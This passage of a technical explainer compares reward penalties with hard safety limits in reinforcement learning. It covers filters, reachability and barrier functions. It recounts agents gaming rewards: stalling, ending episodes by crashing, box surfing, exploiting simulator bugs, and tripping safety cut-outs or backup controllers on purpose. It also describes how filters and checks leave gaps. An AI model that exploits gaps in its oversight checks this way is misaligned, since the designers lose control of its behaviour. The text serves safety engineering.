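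Steering an early version of the model on speed improved that score by 51.3 points, but 76% of its road users stalled (moved less than 10 centimetres per tenth of a second), and the average speed was 61% of the recorded speed. Steering the main version improved the score by only 8.15 points, and the average speed was about 95% of the recorded speed. With steering, 65% of road users stalled, compared with about 63% without it.

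Lu and colleagues had revised how the model learned about safety, but a version trained for equally long without that revision stalled hardly more often than the main one. Longer training and other changes to the model probably produced most of the improvement. It did not come from repairing the speed score, because standing still remained the best way to score. When the team steered the main model five times as strongly, its speed fell to 89% of the recorded level. They recommend pairing such scores with direct checks that the traffic is still moving.

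Another cheap way to avoid penalties is to end the episode. Suppose a delivery robot pays 1 for every step until it arrives, which is meant to make it hurry. With 20 steps left, finishing the trip costs 20. If a crash costs 10 and ends the episode, crashing is better by 10. To deter it, the crash penalty has to exceed the cost of carrying on:

crash penalty > c × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 per step adds up to about 18.2 when twenty steps are left, and to 100 in an endless episode. A penalty that works near the destination may therefore be too small at the start of a long trip.

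Rewards for each step create the opposite incentive. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and a reward of 5 for completing its task, which ends the episode, it gets more total reward by delaying completion as long as it can.

Designers can remove the incentive to crash by applying the per-step penalty until the scheduled end of the episode, even after a crash. In the example, the total penalty for crashing is then 20 + 10 = 30. The same precaution is useful with a hard limit, because if a safety cut-out ends the trial, an agent can trip it on purpose to avoid the remaining penalties.

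### Slipping past the measurement

A penalty depends on a measurement, and an agent loses no reward for behaviour just outside what that measurement covers. If a robot is penalised only for torque above 12 newton-metres, it can hold 11.9 all day without a penalty, even though this may heat the motor more than a short burst at 15 would.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of such surprises. Batra and colleagues were looking for many different ways a simulated humanoid could walk, which they sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed zero contact was impossible. But when they removed the rule that ended a trial if the torso dropped too low, the humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. This gait would have scored almost perfectly under a penalty for heavy footfalls.

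In another of these accounts, people trained a robot hand to grasp objects by judging video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

The measurement problem is worse when breaking a limit also distorts the reading that sets the reward. On a real legged robot, hard impacts with the ground can overload the motion sensors, which then report too high a speed. If the reward depends on that reading, stamping increases the reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds a fault of this kind into Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose usual reward favours forward speed and penalises contact force. The modified reward adds a bonus of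 ten times the contact force whenever the force exceeds 400 and the speed exceeds 3.5, in the simulator's units. Each step that meets both conditions therefore earns a bonus of more than 4,000, far more than enough to cancel the penalty.

Over ten training runs, a standard learning algorithm trained with the fault ended with lower true performance, measured without the bonus, than the same algorithm trained without the fault. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that it walked worse because gaits with such high forces are too unstable to learn well. The researchers planted this fault and made exploiting it highly rewarding, so the experiment shows how a learner responds to such a fault but not how common these faults are.

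They also tested a defence that forecasts two policies whenever an experience brings an unexpected reward, one that has learned from the experience and one that has not. It discards the experience if the first policy scores lower by the agent's current estimates. With this defence, Ant performed about as well as it did without the fault. In a small grid-based task, discarding suspicious experiences worked better than relabelling them with a large penalty. The penalised experiences stayed in the agent's memory and discouraged the exploit in the forecasts too, so the forecasts no longer showed where the exploit would lead. The defence needs some early data without hacking, and it fails if the agent's own estimates already favour the exploit.

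### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo simulator. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The hiders had a head start.

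The first builds had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then added a hard limit, in the form of walls around the play area, and a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, agents lost 10 points of reward for going too far outside an 18-metre square. Being hidden instead of seen earned hiders 2 more points per step, so the penalty cancelled the gain from five steps of successful hiding.

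With that escape closed, the teams developed a series of strategies inside the play area. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Within another 10 million, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage.

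But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to surf on boxes. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, and the simulation let them do this without touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and gripped it could push both itself and the box. A person standing on a box cannot do this, because they have nothing outside the box to push against. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

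The hiders also found an error in how MuJoCo handles contact between objects. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. In this case a barrier failed, whereas box surfing came from the way the designers let agents move.

The reward measured whether the seekers could see the hiders, as intended, and neither exploit depended on a badly chosen penalty. The simulated physics was the hard limit, and the agents could do anything it allowed, including things that real physics forbids. In a blog post about the experiment, OpenAI says agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in ways the designers did not intend.

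Agents can also exploit gaps in the software around a simulation. Dharna and colleagues recount a case in which agents controlled armies in the game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control instead of learning to fight. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well enough to earn them a high reward. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over. Any safety filter that hands control to a competent backup could create the same incentive for an agent to trigger the backup.

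Box surfing would fail on a real machine because it relies on an error in the simulated physics, but a robot that has learned to stand still because of a flaw in its reward can also do so in reality.

Designers can overlook what physics makes possible even on real hardware, where there are no simulator bugs. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search worked on real hardware, and the score rewarded a strong signal that stayed steady over two milliseconds. One circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating steadily. It had become a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. The set-up did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself.

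### Blocking one strategy at a time

Designers usually respond to an exploit by blocking it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, explains in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* why this may not be enough. If a designer penalises the strategy an agent considers best, the next-best strategy may be a very similar one that avoids the penalty.

His example is an imagined AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. Each penalty works until the AI becomes capable enough to think of more options. It considers cocaine, then a new drug that is not on the list, then a machine that administers heroin for it, and then paying people to administer it.

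The argument depends on three conditions. The agent must search for whatever achieves its goal, so that if a designer blocks one strategy, the agent will favour a similar one for the same reason. The situation must be too complicated for anyone to list all the similar strategies. The designer must also be unable to specify exactly what counts as a good outcome. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) does not meet the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square to confirm that none gives the same advantage.

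Yudkowsky writes mainly about penalties, but *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* also applies the argument to added constraints. The hide-and-seek results support this. The hiders locked the ramps far from their shelter, which blocked the seekers' strategy physically without changing the reward. The seekers then found a similar strategy, in which they climbed the locked ramps onto a box and rode it to the shelter.

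A torque clip set at 12 newton-metres blocks every torque above that limit, because torque is a single number. But if the designer wants to prevent damage to a gearbox, the clip blocks only one cause. Vibration, impacts and long periods just under the limit can still damage it. Both penalties and hard limits therefore leave gaps when there are more ways to cause the harm than the designer can list.

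In a comment on the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees with much of the argument but thinks people are unlikely to build an advanced AI that maximises one quantity with improvised penalties for bad solutions, because that approach looks doomed. Designers of robot controllers routinely use such rewards, though their systems are far less capable than the ones he has in mind.

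Yudkowsky recommends approving a limited range of strategies instead of banning bad ones from an unlimited range. A safety filter that permits only actions known to keep a machine within a set of safe states follows the same principle. But the filter relies on a model to predict what each action will do, and an error in the model can cause it to permit a harmful action.

### Paying the price or finding a gap

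The torque example shows how penalties and hard limits change an agent's incentives. Suppose again that extra torque adds 0.5 to the task reward. The agent might exceed the limit openly, or in a way that the penalty does not measure or the barrier does not stop. The table gives the net gain from each.

| Protection | Exceeding the limit openly | Exceeding it through a gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | No gap needed |
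| Penalty of 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hard limit | Impossible | 0.5 |

A penalty lowers the reward for openly exceeding the limit, and a hard limit prevents it. But an agent that exploits a gap in either one still gains 0.5, because neither makes the extra torque less useful for the task.

Penalties can discourage an agent from searching for gaps in a way that hard limits alone do not. A hider that pushed a ramp against the wall and failed lost only time, so it could keep trying different angles. If every push against the wall had been penalized, training would have discouraged the failed attempts and might have steered the hiders away before they found the angle that worked. An intervention penalty adds this deterrent to a hard limit, but it applies only when the limit catches the attempt, so an agent that already knows a way through is not penalized.

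## How does a hard limit decide which actions to allow?

A safety filter combines a test that determines whether an action is safe in the current state with a rule for handling unsafe actions, which can be masking, replacement or projection. For a limit on states, the test has to predict which state the action will lead to. Krasowski and colleagues write the test as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the filter can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The test may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

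### Stopping before a wall

Suppose an agent is driving a cart towards a wall at 10 m/s. The cart can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the agent chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The stopping distance from speed v at a steady deceleration B is v²/(2B), which here is 100/10 = 10 m. If the cart is 9 m from the wall, it has not yet broken any limit, but the agent can no longer prevent a crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls such situations the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

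The safe set therefore contains only the states in which the cart can still stop. With d for the distance to the wall, these are the states where

d ≥ v²/(2B)

The speed rule for the Franka arm, which lowers the permitted speed as a joint nears its stop, comes from the same calculation.

To test an action, the filter works out where the cart will be one step later and checks whether that state is in the safe set. An acceleration a held for a time T moves the cart by vT + ½aT² and changes its speed to v + aT. The action is safe if

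d − vT − ½aT² ≥ (v + aT)²/(2B)

The table applies this to four possible commands at 10 m/s.

| Command | Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance covered in the step | Stopping distance afterwards | Total distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | −5 | 0.98 m | 9.03 m | 10.0 m |
| Brake gently | −2.5 | 0.99 m | 9.51 m | 10.5 m |
| Speed up | 2 | 1.01 m | 10.40 m | 11.4 m |
| Coast | 0 | 1.00 m | 10.00 m | 11.0 m |

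At 11.2 m from the wall, the filter has to forbid speeding up, even though the crash would be about two seconds away. At 10 m, it can allow only hard braking.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the same inequality to prove that a cruise controller will keep a car from hitting the one in front. It adds a condition for steps in which the cars stop getting closer and start to separate. The cars are closest partway through such a step, so checking only the end would miss a collision at that point.

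For any system, the safe actions are those whose possible next states all lie in the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls a filter perfect if it leaves all of these actions alone and changes all others. Designers rarely know the whole safe set of a complicated machine, so they often use a smaller region within it. This works if the region is control-invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some action keeps the system inside. For example, a designer could pretend that the cart brakes at only 4 m/s². The filter would still prevent crashes, but at 10 m/s it would have to keep the cart at least 12.5 m from the wall.

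### Masking

A mask applies the test before the agent chooses. Suppose the cart is 11.2 m from the wall and the agent's policy gives each of the four commands a probability of 0.25. Speeding up fails the test, so the mask sets its probability to zero and divides each of the other three by their sum, 0.75, which raises them to about 0.33.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use the same numbers to show what happens during learning. A policy network gives each action a score l, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

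pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σ exp(lⱼ)

The mask replaces the forbidden action's score with a large negative number, such as −100 million, which makes the action's probability practically zero. Training then changes the scores in proportion to a gradient. If the agent takes the first of four actions and receives a reward of 1, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) without the mask and (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33) with the third action masked. The masked action's gradient is zero, so this experience doesn't change its score.

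Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and the usual theory of policy gradients covers both cases.

A mask has to test every action before the agent can choose one, which is easy with four commands. But Krasowski and colleagues warn that if a filter has time to verify only one or two actions per step, the agent cannot explore enough alternatives to find the best one.

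### Replacement

Replacement tests only the action that the agent has chosen. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the standard design, known as the simplex architecture. It combines a primary controller, which can be a learned policy or a human pilot, with a simpler backup controller. Each step works as follows:

1. The primary controller proposes an action.
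2. A monitor uses a model to calculate the next state.
3. If that state is in the control-invariant region, the machine carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller acts instead.

At 11.2 m, speeding up would leave the cart 10.19 m from the wall, but it would need 10.40 m to stop, so the backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The cart cannot leave the region, because the backup always keeps it inside and the monitor accepts other commands only if they also keep it inside. This proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can retrain that controller without repeating the proof.

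F-16 fighters carry a backup controller called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. If it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

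The system also had to avoid intervening too early, since pilots might switch it off if it interrupted them needlessly. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

Near the edge of the region, a simplex system can switch rapidly between its two controllers, which may wear out the actuators. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until a release condition is met. The F-16 system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

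Krasowski and colleagues describe another form of replacement, which picks a safe action at random. To do this, the filter needs the range of safe actions, whereas a backup controller needs only one safe action.

### Projection

Projection looks for the smallest change that makes the agent's action safe. If a is the proposed action and u the one the machine will carry out, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − a‖² subject to φ(s, u) = 1

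When the cart is 11.2 m from the wall, the stopping inequality permits any acceleration from −5 to 0.97 m/s². The limit therefore reduces a request for 2 m/s² to 0.97 and leaves a request for −1 unchanged. At the same speed but closer to the wall, the correction is larger. A request for 2 m/s² becomes braking at 2.47 m/s² at 10.5 m, and at 5 m/s² at 10 m.

These gradual corrections avoid the abrupt switching of the simplex design, but Hobbs and colleagues note that they generally take more computation. The filter also needs a measure of the distance between actions, which is obvious for accelerations but may not be for a choice between separate operating modes.

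### Masking a continuous range of actions

A policy that chooses an exact acceleration usually outputs a bell curve over possible values, and the agent draws its action from that curve. Projection changes every draw above 0.97 to 0.97, so the cart uses that value far more often than it would if it followed the curve. A backup controller changes those same draws to −5.

Krasowski and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first masking method for continuous actions. It rescales the full range of actions to fit inside the safe one:

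new action = safe minimum + (action − full minimum) × (safe width / full width)

Their version requires the two ranges to have the same centre. The cart's full range, −5 to 2, is centred on −1.5. At 11.2 m, the widest safe range with that centre is −3.97 to 0.97, which excludes the hardest braking. The rescaling also changes actions that were already safe. For example, a request to coast becomes braking at about 0.44 m/s².

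A truncated distribution avoids both problems. It keeps the part of the bell curve that lies over safe actions, removes the rest and divides by the area Z that remains:

new probability density = old density / Z for safe actions, and 0 for all others

This is the continuous version of dividing 0.25 by 0.75. If the cart's bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 83% of its area lies below 0.97, so dividing by 0.83 raises the density of every safe action by a factor of about 1.2.

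Z has a simple formula when there is a single action, or several whose limits are independent. It is hard to calculate when the limits are linked, as when two motors share a power supply. Earlier work avoided calculating Z by drawing actions from the truncated curve but updating the policy with probabilities from the original one. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff argue in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2026) that such updates can point in the wrong direction because they ignore how Z changes when the curve moves.

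They estimate Z by fitting one box inside the set of safe actions and another around it. Z is easy to calculate for a box, and the true value lies between the two results. To choose an action, their program samples from the original curve up to 100 times and keeps the first safe result. If all 100 fail, it switches to a random walk inside the safe set, which is slower but always produces a safe action. Errors in Z can slow learning, but they cannot make an action unsafe, because the program only uses actions from the safe set.

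Stolz and colleagues tested the method with two learning algorithms on three simulated tasks. In two of them, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Agents updated with the original probabilities largely failed to learn these tasks, while those updated with the better estimates of Z earned much higher rewards. In the third task, stabilising a quadrotor, the original probabilities worked slightly better than the estimates in one comparison. The outer box often produced the best agents even though its estimates of Z were the least accurate. Stolz and colleagues suspect that the other estimates became numerically unstable when Z was very small.

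### Finding the safe set of a larger machine

The cart has only two state variables, distance and speed, and one obvious way to escape danger. A seven-jointed arm has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and no simple formula for its safe set. Designers have four main ways to find a safe set or a usable part of it.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | How cost grows with more state variables |
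|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | The largest possible safe set, apart from numerical error | Equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | Exponentially |
| Control barrier function | The system stays inside a chosen region | Equations of motion and a suitable function | Slowly while running, but finding the function gets harder |
| Forward simulation | A backup can rescue the system from every state it is allowed to enter | A backup controller and an accurate simulation of it | Slowly, since each check simulates only a few paths |
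| Learned approximation | Nothing without separate verification | Equations or a simulator to train on | No grid, but training gets harder |

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works backwards from failure. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system safe and a disturbance, such as wind, tries to make it fail. The method gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin that the system will reach if both sides play perfectly. At the start, V is simply ℓ(x), the current distance from the limit. In discrete time, a program then repeats the update

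V(x) ← min(ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state))

where u is the control and d here stands for the disturbance. The first pass finds the states in which a crash is unavoidable within one step, the second pass those within two steps, and so on. For the cart, the values for speeds up to 10 m/s settle after about 20 passes, because the cart can stop within two seconds.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the disturbance can respond to the controller's choice at every instant, so a state that passes the test is safe against the worst disturbance within the assumed bounds. The result also includes the control that keeps the system safe, and this can serve as a backup controller.

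The usual method stores V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 grid points, a four-variable system needs 100 million, and the arm would need 10²⁸. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at around five variables. Some larger systems split into parts that a program can solve separately, and Bansal and colleagues report results for quadrotor models with six and ten variables.

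Faster hardware has made small problems much easier. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on one graphics processor. That is fast enough to recalculate the safe set during operation as the wind or road surface changes, whereas earlier systems relied on a set calculated in advance. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable, but 220 milliseconds with 51. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that computation time still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they recommend other methods for problems with more than four.

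### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid by describing a region with a formula. The function h(x) is positive inside the region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If h starts positive, this rule keeps it at or above h(0) × exp(−αt), which never reaches zero. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state has an available control that satisfies the rule. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) combines the rule with projection, so the filter chooses the control closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the rule. In many machines, the control enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes the search a quadratic program that computers can solve quickly.

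For the cart, a suitable function is the distance that would be left after stopping, h = d − v²/10. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/5), so the rule becomes

a ≤ 5 × (αh/v − 1)

At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the rule requires full braking. Farther from the edge, the designer's choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 10 m/s, the cart may coast until it is 11 m from the wall if α = 10 per second, but it must start braking at 20 m if α = 1 per second.

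The rule assumes that the controller updates continuously. With α = 10 and 11.2 m left, it permits an acceleration of 1.0 m/s². If the cart held that acceleration for a 0.1-second step, it would then need about 6 millimetres more than the remaining distance to stop. The earlier inequality, which includes the length of the step, permits only 0.97 m/s².

Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The distance to the wall, h = d, does not qualify because its rate of change is −v, which the cart's acceleration cannot alter immediately. The rule can therefore fail with no command available to restore it. Actuator limits can also conflict with the safety rule and leave the quadratic program without a solution. For systems with linear equations of motion, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that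 identify regions where a solution always exists.

### Simulating a backup

A filter can also test a single state by simulating what the backup controller would do from there. It allows an action if the backup could then bring the machine to a known safe condition, such as standing still, without breaking a limit. For the cart, this means simulating about two seconds of braking at each step. The arm's simulation has to track 14 numbers instead of two, but that is still far easier than filling in a grid of 10²⁸ points.

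However, the filter counts a state as safe only if its backup controller can reach safety from it. If a car's backup can brake but not steer, the filter will reject states from which the car could avoid a crash only by swerving. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a filter may also override an agent whose own plan was safe, because it bases its safety check on the backup.

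Kim and colleagues compare two ways of choosing when the backup would take over. Model predictive shielding lets the agent act for one step and simulates the backup from there. Gatekeeper tries many switching times and accepts the plan if any of them works. Suppose a car is approaching a railway crossing with no train due for a minute. Model predictive shielding would stop the car before the tracks if braking one step later would leave it standing on them. Gatekeeper could let the car cross, because braking on the far side is also safe. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the agent in control wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes elsewhere.

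The backup controller does not have to be reliable. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the filter can store the last plan that passed the test and follow it if the backup fails to produce a new one. A neural network can therefore propose the escape plans, as long as the filter checks them. But the check depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre. A larger known safe region shortens the simulation, because the backup can reach it sooner.

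### Learning the safe set

For machines with many state variables, researchers train neural networks to approximate V. Oh and colleagues list applications in walking, manipulation, air traffic control and high-speed car racing. A trained network computes V quickly without a grid, but Weekly and Bayen note that its values are harder to certify. If a network overestimates the cart's margin by half a metre, the filter will let the cart go half a metre past the last point where it could have stopped. A network that is accurate on average can still overestimate the margin in rare states, so the filter has no hard guarantee unless someone bounds the error.

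### What a guarantee covers

Krasowski and colleagues prove the basic guarantee that if a system starts in a state the filter has verified as safe, some sequence of verified actions will keep it safe. The proof goes step by step, since every verified action leads to a state that has another verified action.

The filter can prevent a collision only if the cart starts with enough room to stop. If the cart starts 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even if the filter brakes at once.

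The model also has to assume the machine's worst performance. If the cart's brakes deliver between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s² depending on the floor, the designer must use 4.5, which raises the stopping distance from 10 m to 11.1 m. On an oily floor where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the cart would need 12.5 m and the guarantee would not apply. If a disturbance has no upper bound, a hard guarantee is generally impossible. Even small disturbances can matter if the barrier function was designed without accounting for them. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the system may stay only within an enlarged version of the region, so the designer should leave room between the original region and the real limit.

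A hard limit also needs a margin for numerical error. Weekly and Bayen warn that the lower-precision arithmetic behind their fastest results can misclassify states in a thin band along the edge of the safe set, and they recommend treating that band as uncertain.

Finally, a guarantee covers only the limits that the designer has modelled. A filter that stops the cart before the wall may brake so hard that the cart loses its load. The F-16 system has additional rules for this reason, such as not starting a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. A filter also cannot control other people or vehicles, which may hit even a stationary robot. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers therefore often promise only that the machine will not cause a collision.

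## Do agents learn better with penalties or inside hard limits?

A safety filter affects what an agent learns as well as what a machine does. It can keep the agent from spending most of its training on forbidden actions. But because it changes what follows from the agent's requests, it can also make some mistakes harder to unlearn. Hard limits have produced large gains in some experiments, but some agents have failed to learn under them. The results depend largely on how the filter handles a forbidden request and whether the agent can tell that its request was bad.

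### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón, who proved that masking gives the correct gradient, also ran an early direct comparison of masks and penalties. Their agent had to collect resources in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. At each step, the agent chose a unit on the map and gave it an order. It received a reward of 1 when a worker picked up a resource and another 1 when the worker delivered it. Each game lasted at most 200 steps.

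The agent usually had only two units to command, a base and a worker. A randomly chosen square contains one of them one time in eight on a 4 × 4 map, but only one time in 288 on a 24 × 24 map.

In the penalty versions, the game ignored invalid orders and subtracted 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 from the reward for each one. In the masked version, the agent could choose only valid units to command or attack, but it could still give a valid unit an impossible order. The table shows the average reward per game at the end of training, over four runs of 500,000 steps each. The last column shows how the masked agents performed without the mask.

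| Map | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.3 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Masked agents reached a score of 40 on every map, within the first 9% to 18% of training. Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and a penalty of 1 did not work on any. With that penalty, agents on the three smaller maps had stopped choosing invalid units by the end of training, but they collected almost nothing. On the largest map, they still chose an invalid unit about 50 times per game on average, though that average could come from one run in four that did so at nearly every step.

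On the largest map, a penalty of 1 point for each invalid choice discourages an agent from trying anything. An untrained agent that picks squares at random chooses an invalid unit about 199 times in a 200-step game and loses about 199 points, while collecting and delivering a resource earns 2. Removing the penalty avoids this problem but gives the agent no reason to stop choosing invalid units. Agents trained that way on the same map were still doing so at almost 198 of the 200 steps when training ended.

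Masked agents also found their first reward much sooner, after about 250 to 400 steps, compared with 2,000 to 17,000 for the penalised agents. The penalised agents eventually found a reward on every map, but on the larger maps they did not learn to do so repeatedly.

Invalid orders never took effect in any version of the game, so the penalised agents faced a hard limit too. Masking helped because it applied the limit before the agents chose, which left them fewer options to search. A filter that refuses bad requests after the agent has chosen does not reduce the number of options the agent must search.

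However, an agent trained with a mask learns little about what the mask forbids, because training never directly lowers a masked action's score. After Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, agents on the two largest maps chose an invalid unit in at least 150 of the 200 steps. On the three larger maps, agents with the mask removed still earned far more than any penalised agent.

Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, propose a remedy for factory scheduling, where only a few of the possible moves are valid at any time. They add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

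added loss = λ × (total probability that the policy gives to invalid actions)

If the policy gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.25, an added loss term can lower that probability without the agent ever trying the action, whereas a penalty in the reward affects only actions the agent has tried. The program has to calculate the added loss from the probabilities before masking, because the mask sets those of forbidden actions to zero.

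The mask's implementation also affects learning. Huang and Ontañón tested a version that chose actions with the mask but updated the policy with the unmasked probabilities. On the smallest map, this version earned 59.6 because the agent learned to cross the map and collect extra resources. On the largest map, it took 49% of the training to reach 40, and its policy changed much more sharply between updates than with proper masking.

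### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Unlike the actions in this game, a robot's actions are usually continuous, and many of them are safe. Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of filter on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright and a simulated quadrotor that had to hover. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, and random disturbances pushed it around. The researchers trained five learning algorithms, including two versions of PPO, ten times each. All three filters used the same safe set, so any differences came from how the filters handled unsafe actions.

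Agents trained with a filter never broke the limits, while unfiltered agents broke them during training and kept breaking them after their learning had levelled off. Filtered agents also earned more reward at the start of training and learned about as fast as unfiltered ones, or faster.

On the quadrotor, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking, averaged over the five algorithms. It also intervened less often than projection, even though the version tested replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, which seems cruder than projection's choice of the nearest safe action.

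A likely reason is that random replacement makes an excessive request less attractive. In the earlier example, the cart is 11.2 m from the wall and its largest safe acceleration is 0.97 m/s². Suppose that accelerating at 0.97 m/s² is worth 5 to the agent and that a random safe acceleration is worth 3 on average. A request for 2 m/s² is then worth 5 under projection, the same as a request for 0.97 m/s², but only 3 on average under random replacement. Random replacement therefore gives the agent a reason to stay within the limit without an added penalty.

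Projection had practical problems too. It always chose an action on the edge of the safe range, which often left the agent with fewer safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe requests in a row, the range could become so small that slight numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution, so the program needed a fallback.

Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. Krasowski and colleagues used their own rescaling method, which can exclude many safe actions, so the quadrotor result reflects that method more than masking in general.

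### Learning from a changed action

When a filter changes an action, the programmer has to decide what the learning algorithm should record. Suppose the agent requests 2 m/s², the filter reduces it to 0.97, and the environment returns a reward of 5. With an intervention penalty of 1, Krasowski and colleagues' four options would look like this:

| What the algorithm records | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
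| The request | 2 | 5 |
| The request, with a penalty | 2 | 4 |
| The executed action | 0.97 | 5 |
| Both of the previous two | 2 and 0.97 | 4 and 5 |

For both replacement and projection, recording the request with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Filtered agents trained this way outperformed the average unfiltered agent. The benefit was greatest with projection, as expected from the cart example, because projection alone gives the agent no reason to avoid excessive requests. The researchers did not test the penalty with masking because a masked agent never makes an unsafe request.

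Recording the executed action helped with projection but made replacement worse. PPO is designed to train on data from its current policy, and a randomly chosen replacement may be an action the policy would rarely choose. A projected action is usually closer to the one the policy originally chose.

A simple constant penalty was enough in these experiments, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning and that the penalty could fail because of reward hacking. Suppose the cart earns 10 for parking close to the wall, but early in training it triggers the filter 15 times on the way. With a penalty of 1 per intervention, the trip's total reward is -5, so the agent does better by staying where it is. Like the robot that stands still to protect its motors, it may never practise enough to make the trip worthwhile.

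The two test tasks made this failure unlikely. An agent that keeps a pendulum upright or a quadrotor hovering earns the most reward in the middle of its safe set, so a penalty for approaching the edge also pushes it toward higher reward.

### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues prove that hard limits need not reduce the performance an agent can eventually reach, though many researchers have assumed they do. With a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and allows every safe one, the best filtered policy earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the limits.

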